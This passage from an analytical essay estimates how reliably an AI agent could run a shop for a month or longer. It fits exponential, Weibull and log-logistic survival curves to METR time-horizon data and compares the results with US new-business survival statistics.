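This gives an 89% chance of getting through a 160-hour month. Leaving out the seven survivors would give one failure per 223 hours and a 49% chance. Counting them as failures when the trial stopped would give 67%. Both shortcuts underestimate the agent's reliability because the owner ended the trial before the survivors failed. The 89% estimate is also uncertain because it is based on only three failures, and the 95% lower limit on the monthly chance is 74%.

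The calculation is valid only if runs are stopped for reasons unrelated to how they were going. If the owner ends a trial early because a shop seems to be in trouble, the run was probably about to fail, and treating it as an ordinary stopped run understates the agent's failure rate. Under the definition used here, such a stop is a human rescue, so it counts as a fatal failure.

### Why many short runs can mislead

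Running copies of the agent side by side can replace one long test if the failure rate is constant. If 114 copies each run a shop for one 40-hour week without a fatal failure, they complete 28 months of work in total. Reliability Analytics' *MTBF Test Time Calculator* treats one unit tested for 100 hours as equivalent to ten units tested for ten hours each, under the same condition.

If the failure rate changes the longer an agent runs, 114 one-week trials without a failure only measure the rate in the first week. For example, an agent that loses 4% of its starting cash every week will never go bankrupt in a one-week trial, however many copies the owner runs, but every copy will go bankrupt in week 25, during the sixth month. The owner would miss this by counting only fatal failures, but could see the losses in the accounts.

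The failure rate of many kinds of equipment changes with age. NIST describes a "bathtub" curve, in which the rate starts high, falls over the first weeks or months, stays flat for a long time, then rises as parts wear out. Short trials of an agent could overstate its long-run failure rate if most mistakes happen while it is learning how the shop works, or understate it if debts, outdated notes and bad contracts take months to cause damage. To estimate the failure rate in month six, the owner needs some copies of the agent that have run that long.

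Long trials are also difficult because the agent has to stay the same throughout. According to the chapter on Littlewood and Rushby's approach, failure-free hours count only if the software never changes and the operating conditions match the intended use exactly. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that leading models can complete would double almost eight times during a 28-month trial. The owner would have to either restart the count with each new model or finish with a well-tested but outdated agent. A mixture of long and short runs is probably the best an owner can do.

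### How human businesses compare

Human owners fail too, so their record can help set a reasonable survival target. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that a moderately dependable surgical robot could often reduce risk, because the human activity it replaces is also prone to failure.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks establishments, meaning individual business locations. Of the private-sector establishments born in the year to March 2013, 79.6% were still operating a year later, 50.6% after five years and 34.7% after ten. An annual survival rate s converts to a monthly closure rate of −ln(s)/12, which gives 1.9% a month for the first year. In retail, where 84.2% survived the first year, the rate was 1.4%.

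An older cohort shows a different pattern. Knaup and Piazza (2007), in *Business Employment Dynamics data*, followed 212,182 new US businesses that opened in the second quarter of 1998. The table compares the two cohorts. Each year's survival rate is the share of businesses open at the start of that year that were still open at the end of it.

| Year of life | 1998 cohort: survived the year | Closures per month | 2013 cohort: survived the year | Closures per month |
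|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 1.7% | 79.6% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 1.8% | 86.6% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 82.6% | 1.6% | 89.1% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 81.7% | 1.7% | 90.1% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 86.3% | 1.2% | 91.5% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 89.9% | 0.9% | 92.3% | 0.7% |
| 7 | 90.5% | 0.8% | 91.6% | 0.7% |

The 1998 cohort of businesses closed at an almost constant rate for four years, much as the constant-hazard model predicts, and then the rate halved. In the 2013 cohort, the rate fell from the second year on. Part of the difference may come from which businesses were counted. Knaup and Piazza left out new branches of existing firms and followed businesses through mergers and changes of ownership, whereas the regular statistics count a chain's new branch as a birth.

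Recent cohorts look similar in their first year. LendingTree's *22.1% of New US Businesses Close Within a Year* uses the Bureau's data for establishments that opened in the year to March 2024, and its headline figure corresponds to 2.1% a month. Axios (2025) reports that 51.6% of businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 were still open five years later, so an average of 1.1% closed each month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *1-year survival rates for new business establishments by year and location* (2024) gives rates from 71.4%, for businesses born in the South Atlantic states in 2008, to 84.6%, for those born in the Pacific states in 2021. These correspond to monthly failure rates of 2.8% and 1.4%, so a recession and a bad location together only about doubled the rate.

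These figures probably understate early closures. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Frequently Asked Questions*, the age data compare one March with the next, so they omit a shop that opens in June and closes by Christmas. Knaup found in *Characteristics of Survival* that 13% of the establishments that opened in the second quarter of 1998 closed within six months, which is 2.3% a month.

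So a new human business has roughly a 98% chance of surviving a month. If an agent's chance were 90%, 28% of its shops would be left after a year, compared with about 80% of the human ones. To match the 1.9% monthly failure rate while doing a full-time manager's work, an agent needs a half-life of about 5,800 human-hours, 146 times that of the 40-hour agent. An agent that replaced a whole staff would need an even longer half-life. Knaup and Piazza's businesses started with 3.8 employees on average, and if all of them worked full time, an agent would need a half-life of about 24,000 human-hours to match them.

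Closure and fatal failure are different events, though. Some owners close a sound business to retire or take a better job, which makes the human record look worse than if only failures counted. Human businesses are also often rescued by a bank loan, a new accountant or a relative who works weekends, and each of these cases is recorded as survival. The 98% is therefore a fair standard if the agent's owner counts only insolvency as failure, but too strict if the owner counts every rescue, since few new businesses would have a 98% chance of getting through a month without one.

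The closure rate for human-run businesses is also known far more precisely than any agent's failure rate is likely to be soon. In the 1998 cohort, 39,803 businesses closed in the first year, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 1%. Showing that an agent does as well would take about 158 months of work without a fatal failure.

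## Choosing between exponential, Weibull and log-logistic curves

The half-lives in the previous section assume a constant failure rate. If the rate falls as the work goes on, an agent with a 40-hour horizon has a better chance of getting through a month in the shop than the exponential curve implies. But the agent needs a much longer horizon than that curve implies before an owner can rely on it for the month. The Weibull and log-logistic curves both allow the failure rate to change, and researchers have fitted them to METR's data.

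### What each curve implies about the failure rate

All three curves pass through 50% at the agent's time horizon, T₅₀. They differ in how fast the chance of success changes on either side of it.

The exponential is S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀), and its failure rate is the same in every hour.

The Weibull curve adds one parameter, the curve shape κ (kappa):

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^κ).

The Weibull curve's failure rate is proportional to t^(κ−1). If κ is 1, the curve is exponential. If κ is below 1, the rate falls with time, as it does for a batch of parts in which the faulty ones break early. If κ is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for parts that wear out.

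The log-logistic curve is the one METR fits, with the slope β in place of κ:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β).

The log-logistic curve's failure rate is β(1 − S(t))/t. It falls throughout if β is 1 or less, but rises before falling if β is above 1. Far beyond the horizon, the rate is close to β/t in either case, so it roughly halves each time the run length doubles.

The table gives the failure rate per human-hour for the 40-hour agent, using κ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, which are typical of the values analysts have found.

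| Hour of work | Exponential | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.7% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| 40th | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 160th | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 480th | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.15% |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves nearly agree up to the horizon but diverge after that. If the agent has already lasted 480 hours, its chance of lasting another 480 is 61% on the log-logistic curve, 20% on the Weibull and 0.024% on the exponential.

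### Hamilton's reanalysis

Hamilton (2026) asked whether an AI agent's failure rate falls as it works. The idea came from Peto's paradox in biology. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a human and lives longer, but it does not get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals have evolved better ways of correcting errors.

To find out, he fitted a Weibull and a log-logistic curve to METR's results for each AI model. He counted a model's success on a task that takes a person t hours as surviving t hours. He compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so only the closeness of fit affects the comparison. He also checked the results with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each parameter.

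The fitted shape was below 1 for every AI model and for the people METR had timed. Leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans were at 0.37. Larger and more capable models had lower failure rates overall, but Hamilton found no link between a model's size and its shape. He cautioned against reading much into this, because the data are limited and the early models failed so many tasks that their curves are hard to fit. On 3 February he reran the analysis on new METR data and found little change. GPT-5 and Claude Opus now had overall failure levels similar to those of humans, but the human shape was still lower.

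Hamilton took the falling failure rate as a sign that agents overcome problems as they go, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve.

The comparison with humans is also weaker than it looks. A person with a 40-hour horizon and a shape of 0.37 would have a 31% chance of completing 160 hours of work, against 20% for an agent with the same horizon and a shape of 0.6. But that person would also fail about one in six tasks that take an hour, which seems too many for a skilled professional. METR says that its contractors often failed for irrelevant reasons, and such failures on short tasks would flatten the human curve. The shape of 0.37 may therefore be a poor guide to how an experienced shopkeeper performs over a month.

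The Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic for seven. The evidence from the hierarchical model was slightly stronger for the log-logistic. Hamilton still considered the Weibull the more natural description of how agents fail, but thought the data were not enough to choose between them.

### Why Ord gave up the constant rate

Hamilton's results persuaded Ord to withdraw his own hypothesis on 4 February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He changed his mind because every model's fitted Weibull shape was significantly below 1. If the true failure rate were constant, the shapes should scatter on both sides of 1. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, because the exponential is a special case of the Weibull, so the Weibull always fits at least as well.

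Ord put the typical shape for agents at about 0.6, the bottom of Hamilton's range. He expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a shape closer to the human one, because its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was ordinary. The fit instead gave it a shape like other agents'. He suspected noise, since there isn't much data on any single model.

He slightly preferred the Weibull to the log-logistic because he found it more plausible in advance, but he stressed that the choice matters a lot at high reliability. By his account, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one twentieth of the log-logistic's.

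Hamilton's figures for this gap contain a misprint. He reports that the Weibull horizon is 10 times shorter than the log-logistic one at 99.9% success, and also that it is 100 times shorter at 99.9%. The first percentage should probably be 99%. If Ord is right that the gap is already twentyfold at 99%, it can't be only tenfold at 99.9%, because it widens as the required reliability rises.

The gap between the Weibull and log-logistic horizons also depends on the fitted parameters. With κ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, the log-logistic horizon is about four times as long as the Weibull horizon at 99% reliability and about ten times as long at 99.9%. For the 40-hour agent, the 99% horizon is 35 minutes on the exponential curve, eight minutes on the log-logistic and two minutes on the Weibull.

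### Testing the exponential with two published numbers

Ord's check on Claude 3.7 Sonnet works for any model with published 50% and 80% horizons. If the failure rate is constant, as in the exponential curve, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. A smaller ratio suggests that the rate falls with time. The ratio is 0.15 for a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 and 0.18 for a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8.

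The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was below a third for 2025 models such as GPT-5, and it is lower for newer models. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, which reproduces METR's announcement, gives an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. METR attributed the gap between the two horizons to a flatter success curve.

The best source for Claude Opus 4.6 is METR's research note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Alexander Barry, 20 March 2026), which gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. METR lists an adjusted 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, 9% higher than the unadjusted one. The unadjusted 80% horizon is therefore about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth of the 50% horizon. With a constant failure rate, it would be almost four hours.

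These numbers include a correction that METR made on 3 March. Its fitting procedure had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, this raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon, so ratios published before March, including the one for Opus 4.5, make the exponential look like a worse fit than it is.

Even the corrected ratio is sensitive to a few failures on easy tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, which raised the ratio to nearly a quarter. Adjusting for errors in the human times instead gives a ratio of about one sixth. Both are still below the ratio of about a third that a constant failure rate would give, so there is still evidence against a constant rate, but it is weaker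 than the ratio of a tenth suggests.

Researchers also disagree about what an 80% horizon is. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits a model in which tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it gives an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random, because the hard tasks pull the average success rate down. METR's own figure was 15 minutes. In the comments, METR staff replied that their method is closer to the random-task definition, and a statistician who works with METR reported that a similar model had given 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. A shop owner needs the random-task version, because the shop's problems will vary in difficulty.

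### A month in the shop on each curve

The table shows the 40-hour agent's chance of getting through different amounts of work, again with κ = 0.6 and β = 0.8.

| Work to get through | Exponential | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 98% | 93% | 95% |
| Vending machine, one month (30 hours) | 59% | 56% | 56% |
| Full-time manager, one month (160 hours) | 6% | 20% | 25% |
| Full-time manager, three months (480 hours) | 0.02% | 5% | 12% |
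| Full-time manager, one year (1,920 hours) | practically zero | 0.08% | 4% |

The manager's month is 160/40 = 4 half-lives long. The exponential curve gives a 0.5⁴, or 6%, chance of getting through it without a failure. The Weibull curve gives 0.5^(4^0.6) = 0.5^2.30, or 20%, and the log-logistic curve gives 1/(1 + 4^0.8) = 1/4.03, or 25%.

The vending machine job lasts a month, which is close to the agent's horizon, so the choice of curve hardly matters. For much longer jobs, curves with a falling failure rate predict a much higher chance of success than the exponential does, but few owners would accept even that chance.

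The order reverses when the owner asks how long a horizon the agent needs. This table gives the 50% horizon, in human-hours, needed to get through the manager's month.

| Chance of getting through 160 hours | Exponential | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 90% | 1,053 | 3,700 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 11,000 | 186,000 | 50,000 |

An owner who wants a 90% chance of success needs a month's work to be short compared with the agent's horizon. On work that short, the Weibull and log-logistic curves predict more failures than the exponential, because their failure rates start high and then fall. Shortening the work removes only the later, safer hours. To cut a small chance of failure to a tenth, the work has to be 10 times shorter on the exponential, 18 times shorter on the log-logistic and 46 times shorter on the Weibull.

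The half-lives in the previous section are therefore the most favourable case. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, the agent needs 4.7 doublings to reach 90% under the exponential curve, 6.0 under the log-logistic and 6.5 under the Weibull.

The figures for 99% are harder to take literally. A task of 186,000 human-hours would take one person more than 90 years of full-time work, and nobody has tested whether a horizon that long is meaningful.

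The result also depends on the parameters. With κ = 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range, the Weibull gives the 40-hour agent a 9% chance of getting through the month, and 90% survival requires a horizon of about 1,300 hours, both close to the exponential's figures. If the agent had the same ratio between its horizons as Opus 4.6, κ would be about 0.49 and β about 0.59. Its chance of getting through the month would rise to between 26% and 30%, but 90% survival would require a horizon of 6,500 to 7,700 hours.

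### How much the choice of curve changes the fit

In its March note, METR compared the log-logistic with alternatives on the same data. Some were small changes, such as capping the chance of success at 99.5% to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Others replaced the curve, for example with a Weibull or a smoothed average that assumes no formula. For Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to the choice of method, reasonable methods changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most of them lowered the 50% horizon, and many raised the 80% horizon.

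METR tested how well each curve predicts by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and scoring its predictions for the missing family. The Weibull and the ordinary log-logistic did about equally well, as Hamilton had found. A log-logistic with one slope shared by all the AI models did better than both, which suggests that much of the variation in slope between models is noise. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is 5.2 times its 80% horizon, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.84. This is a better basis for the 0.8 in the worked example than any single model's slope. It is also a reason to distrust the very flat curve that METR gets when it fits Opus 4.6 alone.

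Nguyen and Fithian started from the shared-slope curve and dropped another of its assumptions. In METR's formula, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They replaced this with a spline, a flexible curve, fitted to data from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. The spline was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. A 30-minute task is therefore hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one, and going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

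If success rates barely change between 2 and 30 minutes, the estimated failure rate is close to zero over that stretch and rises again afterwards. None of the three survival curves can reproduce this pattern, so a smoothly declining failure rate is also a simplification.

The new fits beat the shared-slope curve on all 12 scores that Nguyen and Fithian calculated for tasks left out of the fitting. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, which sit in the flat region. For the strongest models, the fits nearly coincide. The spline therefore helps in interpreting the history of time horizons but does little for an owner whose agent has a 40-hour horizon.

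All these comparisons concern the middle of the curve. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of formula, and puts it at about a factor of two in either direction. When it left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The same 40% drop would cut the 40-hour agent's horizon to 24 hours, and its chance of completing the manager's month would fall from 20% to 11% on the Weibull and from 25% to 18% on the log-logistic.

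### Why the data cannot settle the tails

METR has few results at the two ends of the curve, which an owner needs for a 99% reliability target or a one-year estimate.

Failures are rare on short tasks, so it takes many tasks to count them. Hamilton estimated that telling the Weibull from the log-logistic there would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent of one another. His example gives the same failure rate, 0.01%, for both curves, presumably another misprint, so the estimate is hard to check. Fewer tasks are needed where failures are more common. On one-minute tasks, the 40-hour agent would fail 0.65% of the time on the Weibull and 0.20% on the log-logistic. In 1,000 such tasks, that would be six or seven failures against two, roughly enough to tell the curves apart. METR's spring suite had about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours.

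Running the same tasks more often doesn't solve the problem, because repeated runs add much less information than new tasks would. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one AI model on one task would either all succeed or all fail. In METR's data, 83% do.

METR notes that the extra tasks needed to measure a 99% horizon would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on. The results would also be more sensitive to the method and to broken tasks, since one broken task in a hundred would account for all the failures that a 99% success rate allows.

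Hamilton points out that short and long tasks differ in kind, so even a precise count of failures at the short end of the curve may not help estimate the long end. Misreading a trivial instruction, for example, may be a different problem from losing track of a supplier contract after six weeks.

The Weibull curve gives the 40-hour agent a 5% chance of getting through three months of full-time work, and the log-logistic curve gives it 12%. Distinguishing the two curves with reasonable confidence would require about 70 independent tasks of that length, even if the 50% horizon were known exactly. Timing one person on each task would take about 17 years of work.

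Expert estimates are cheaper than timing people, but METR found that only about 80% of them fall within a factor of four of the true time. A task that an expert puts at 160 hours could take 40 hours, in which case the agent would succeed half the time, or 640 hours, in which case it would almost always fail. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relationship between human time and difficulty may not hold beyond the current tasks. It could flatten, as it does between two and 30 minutes, or become steeper, and METR's formula would not reveal the change.

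## Telling a changing failure rate from tasks that differ

Success can fall with task length in the same way whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works or some tasks are easier than others. Hamilton found Weibull shape parameters below 1, which persuaded Ord to give up the constant failure rate, but they fit both explanations. After a good first month, a shop owner would act differently depending on which explanation is right, and the difference would be greater after an agent has failed.

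### A constant rate that looks like a falling one

Suppose an agent works on tasks of many lengths. Half the tasks are hard for it, with a half-life of 10 human-hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 human-hours. The failure rate stays constant within each task. The table gives the agent's success rate on tasks of each length, and the failure rate an analyst would calculate from the pooled results.

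| Task length | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks | Pooled failure rate per human-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.5% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 99% | 75% | 2.4% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 99% | 62% | 1.5% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 93% | 47% | 0.08% |

The pooled rate falls more than 40-fold, although the agent never becomes safer. Hard tasks make up a fifth of its successes at 20 hours but only about one in a thousand at 100 hours, so by then the pooled rate is almost the same as the rate on easy tasks.

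This pooled curve crosses 50% at 49 hours and 80% at just over seven. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.15, the same as for a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6. An analyst who knew only these two horizons would conclude that the failure rate declines about as fast as Ord thought typical of AI agents.

In 1979, the demographers James Vaupel, Kenneth Manton and Eric Stallard described this effect in human mortality. Frail people tend to die earlier, so those who reach old age are hardier on average than the group they were born into. A population's death rate therefore rises more slowly with age than any one person's risk of dying.

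Ord made the same point about AI agents in his 2025 footnote. By that reasoning, each task could have a constant failure rate even if the combined rate across tasks is not constant, and the fitted shapes that later changed his mind do not contradict that possibility.

### Why a better curve would not help

Ruiqi Zhao, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, worked out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* how much a curve across tasks can reveal about what happens within each one. In Zhao's model, every task has its own difficulty multiplier Z, and the agent's chance of completing a task of t human-hours is

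p = exp(−Z (t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale and k is the within-task shape, which works for a single task as κ does for a whole curve: above 1, the failure rate rises. A success curve like METR's averages p over all the multipliers.

Averaging over easy and hard tasks flattens the curve, as in the mixture above, and never makes it steeper, so the fitted shape is a minimum for k. Zhao proves that a Weibull curve with shape κ can come from any within-task shape of at least κ, but not from a smaller one. The same is true of a log-logistic curve and its slope β.

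A fitted κ of 0.6 could thus mean that all tasks of the same length are equally hard and k is 0.6, so the failure rate on each task falls over time. It could also mean that k is 2, so the failure rate on each task rises in proportion to the time spent, but large differences between tasks hide the rise. Both cases produce exactly the same curve, so more tasks or a closer fit cannot tell them apart. When Zhao simulated an agent with a constant failure rate on tasks of varied difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, lower than Ord's typical 0.6 for real agents.

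The ratio of a model's published 80% horizon to its 50% horizon gives a quick check. A log-logistic curve has a slope of 1 or less exactly when this ratio is at most a quarter. Opus 4.6, with a ratio of a tenth, is in that range, where the rate within tasks may be falling, constant or rising. For a log-logistic curve, a ratio above a quarter would mean a rising rate within tasks. This doesn't hold for every curve, since an exponential curve also has a ratio above a quarter and its failure rate is constant.

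### What a second run of the same task adds

Repeated runs, which are independent attempts by the same agent at the same task, can distinguish a changing failure rate from differences between tasks, because every attempt faces the same difficulty.

In the mixture above, the agent completes 75% of ten-hour tasks. If all those tasks were equally hard, two runs on the same task would both succeed 56% of the time. Instead, both succeed on 25% of the hard tasks and 99% of the easy ones, which averages 62%. A single run on 20-hour tasks also succeeds 62% of the time, because at a constant failure rate two ten-hour runs are as likely to both succeed as one 20-hour run is to succeed. This is true of the hard tasks and the easy tasks separately, so it is true of any mixture of them.

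If the failure rate rises during each task, two fresh ten-hour runs carry less risk than one 20-hour run, because neither reaches the later hours, when the rate is highest. The chance that both succeed then equals the chance of succeeding at one task shorter than 20 hours. If the rate falls during each task, it equals the chance of succeeding at one task longer than 20 hours.

The general rule follows from squaring the formula for p:

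p² = exp(−2Z (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z (2^(1/k) t/s)^k).

Two runs of the same task at length t are as likely to both succeed as one run is at 2^(1/k) times that length. If task length is plotted in doublings, the curve for both runs succeeding is therefore the single-run curve shifted 1/k doublings toward shorter tasks. That shift is one doubling for a constant failure rate (k = 1), half a doubling for k = 2 and 1.7 doublings for k = 0.6. It doesn't depend on task difficulty, so we don't need to know how the tasks differ.

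If the 40-hour agent's success rate follows a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, the chance that one run succeeds on a 40-hour task is 50% whatever k is. The chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is 33% if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1 and 43% if k is 2. That chance would reach 50% if the agent always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest. Measuring differences of a few percentage points takes a lot of tasks.

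METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest, which allows a rough comparison with a constant failure rate. If it succeeded in half its runs on the tasks it sometimes solved, two runs of the same task, averaged over all three groups, would both succeed at least 40% of the time, more than a constant rate implies. The thirds are rounded, though, and a few tasks could move the figure below 36%.

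### Repeated runs in METR's data

Zhao applied this method to METR's two published sets of run-by-run results, one with 41,629 runs on 170 tasks and the other with 24,008 runs on 228 tasks. The sets share 155 tasks, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Zhao estimated 1/k for each AI model, with a 95% interval, and counted models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes as leading models.

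Runs launched at the same moment can fail together, for instance when a server goes down. Such failures make the runs' outcomes agree for reasons unrelated to the task, which biases the estimate towards a rising failure rate. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches, which started at least an hour apart.

| Leading models whose whole interval indicates | 170-task set | 228-task set |
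|---|---|---|
| A falling rate, in any analysis | 0 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| A rising rate, all pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| A rising rate, only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| A rising rate, only tasks METR timed on people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

None of the more than 600 intervals, which cover weaker models as well as leading ones, lay entirely in the range that indicates a falling failure rate. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling rate, which is weaker than showing that the rate doesn't fall. The intervals reuse the same runs many times, so they are much less evidence than 600 independent intervals would be.

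Some of the leading models' estimates are far from 1. In the 170-task set, GPT-5's 1/k is 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54, so its k would be about 3. Opus 4.6 appears only in the 228-task set, where pairs of runs from different batches give 0.57, with an interval that extends just past 1, to 1.05. Only five of the ten leading models could be compared this way because the others had too few tasks with runs in separate batches.

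The last row of the table is the strongest reason for doubt. Without the tasks whose human times are expert estimates, no leading model in the 228-task set has an interval that indicates a rising rate. Removing those tasks widens the intervals, but it also changes the estimates. Across all the AI models Zhao could analyse, the median 1/k was 0.66 on the full set, 0.78 on tasks timed on people and 0.98 on tasks with estimated times. Each kind of task alone looks closer to a constant rate than the two pooled, though the three medians cover slightly different sets of models.

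Pooling tasks timed on people with tasks timed by estimate can create such a gap. If the two groups have different success curves and their shares change with task length, the shift between the one-run and two-run curves depends on the changing shares as well as k. In Zhao's toy example, the true 1/k is 0.5, but the calculated value is 0.32 or 0.70, depending on how the shares change. Errors in the human times could also explain the gap, and Zhao could not establish that either was responsible.

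Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's *The reliability gap* (2026), which Zhao discusses, used the same runs to estimate how long a task can be for an agent to have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. That horizon was on average 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary one in the 170-task set and 2.39 times shorter in the 228-task set. Under a constant failure rate, it would be four times shorter. By the shift rule, the measured ratios give 1/k values of 0.61 and 0.63, again in the range for a rising failure rate, but Merlet Echavarría interprets the ratios only as a gap in reliability. At these ratios, the 40-hour agent would have a 50% chance of completing a task of about 17 hours four times in a row.

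Together, the results make it doubtful that the failure rate falls within tasks and possible that it rises. The firmest evidence for a rise comes from the 170-task set, in which the best model had a horizon of just over three hours. Applying that evidence to a shop that needs 480 human-hours of work over three months would be a very long extrapolation.

### What a rising rate could mean

We can read k as a change in the failure rate during a task only if we assume that a long task behaves like a short one continued. Reading METR's curve as a survival curve requires the same assumption. METR never gave an agent the same task at two lengths, so its data can't be used to test this assumption.

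Without the assumption, a k above 1 means instead that tasks get harder for the agent faster than they get longer for a person. An eight-hour programming task may have more parts that depend on one another than four two-hour tasks put together. A person who understands the program might need only four times as long as for a two-hour task, while the agent's risk of failure grows sixfold. The k would then exceed 1 even if the agent never became more likely to fail as it worked.

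Whether an agent's failure rate rises while it runs a shop depends on why k is above 1. If k is above 1 because mistakes pile up during a run, the failure rate will climb in the shop too. If k is above 1 because METR's longer tasks are more intricate, the failure rate will be no higher in the second month than in the first, since the work is much the same and the suppliers haven't changed, unless the shop itself becomes more complicated.

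Zhao's method makes other assumptions that the data don't confirm. One is that two runs of the same task are independent, and the comparison between batches addresses only part of that problem. Zhao also found no clear sign that runs within a batch agree more than runs from different batches, but the test would usually miss a small effect. To overturn the results for the leading models, the remaining correlation between runs of the same task would have to be large, at least 0.26 in the 228-task set and 0.57 in the 170-task set.

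The spread of difficulty must also be the same for short and long tasks. This is a strong requirement, because a task that takes a person one minute leaves less room for surprises than one that takes a week. Nguyen and Fithian let the spread vary with human time in their model of METR's data, but they did not use it to study how risk changes within a task.

Other problems would hide a rising rate by inflating 1/k. If METR's staff reran long, difficult tasks more often than others, Zhao's estimator could return a 1/k of 1.14 or even 1.73 when the true value is 1. Random errors in the human times have the same effect. ErnestScribbler found that these errors can be large, and when Zhao corrected for them, the estimates for leading models moved further towards a rising rate. The correction is right only if the recorded times scatter around the true ones. It goes too far when an expert gives a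 typical figure and the true times scatter around that.

In *Three hazards under one horizon* (2026), Pranay Mahendrakar argues that the constant rate, the step-by-step accounts and the log-logistic curve describe different levels of the same data, and that the choice between them hardly affects the trend in 50% horizons but affects every forecast at high reliability. Mahendrakar recommends that evaluators publish how often an agent succeeded on each task, not only the averages. Zhao suggests cutting the same task off at several lengths and running agents repeatedly at each length, which would separate the effect of accumulating mistakes from the effect of tasks becoming more intricate.

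### How often agents always or never succeed

Even if k is exactly 1, it matters whether an agent fails by chance or because the task is beyond it. Much of the failure on METR's tasks comes from tasks that are beyond the agent. Zhao's estimate uses the same unanimity that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's sets of runs.

Part of this agreement is specific to the pairing of one AI with one task. Nguyen and Fithian gave each task a difficulty and each AI an ability, but also allowed for extra agreement between runs of the same pair, because a task can suit one AI better than another in ways the two numbers don't account for. A model may therefore be able to do a task that another model of similar overall ability fails every time.

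The spread in difficulty also explains the large gap that Moss calculated between typical and average success. In his model, a sizeable share of METR's tasks were as hard for AI models as ordinary tasks 22 times as long. METR staff compared 80% horizons for a model that seems to have been Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon was about 110 minutes on a task of typical difficulty and five minutes on a random task. METR's own calculation, which also aims at a random task, gave 42 minutes, about eight times as long.

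A statistician who works with METR attributed part of the disagreement to the use of expert estimates of how long tasks take people. Moss's model treats errors in these estimates as differences in difficulty, which makes the tasks look more varied than they are. Zhao's results on the 228-task set have the same weakness, which suggests that analysts should separately fit the tasks that people were timed on before drawing conclusions about reliability.

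The balance varies across benchmarks. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on ten different cases of each type of office task, which is closer to a shop's work than ten runs of one case. An agent running Opus 4.6 succeeded on 78.7% of cases overall, and on all ten cases for 40.6% of the task types. If every type had been equally hard, it would have succeeded on all ten for only about 9% of them.

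*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests language models on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, with three runs per task. Two of the models succeeded in about 59% of runs. One succeeded in all three runs on 51% of the tasks and the other on 43%. If the tasks were equally hard and the runs independent, each model would have done so on about 20%. Across 12 models, 31% of model-task pairs had both successes and failures.

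Many of the cockpit failures look like lapses. For ten of the 12 models, when the model left out a required step in a failed run, more than half the time it had carried out that step in at least one of its other two runs.

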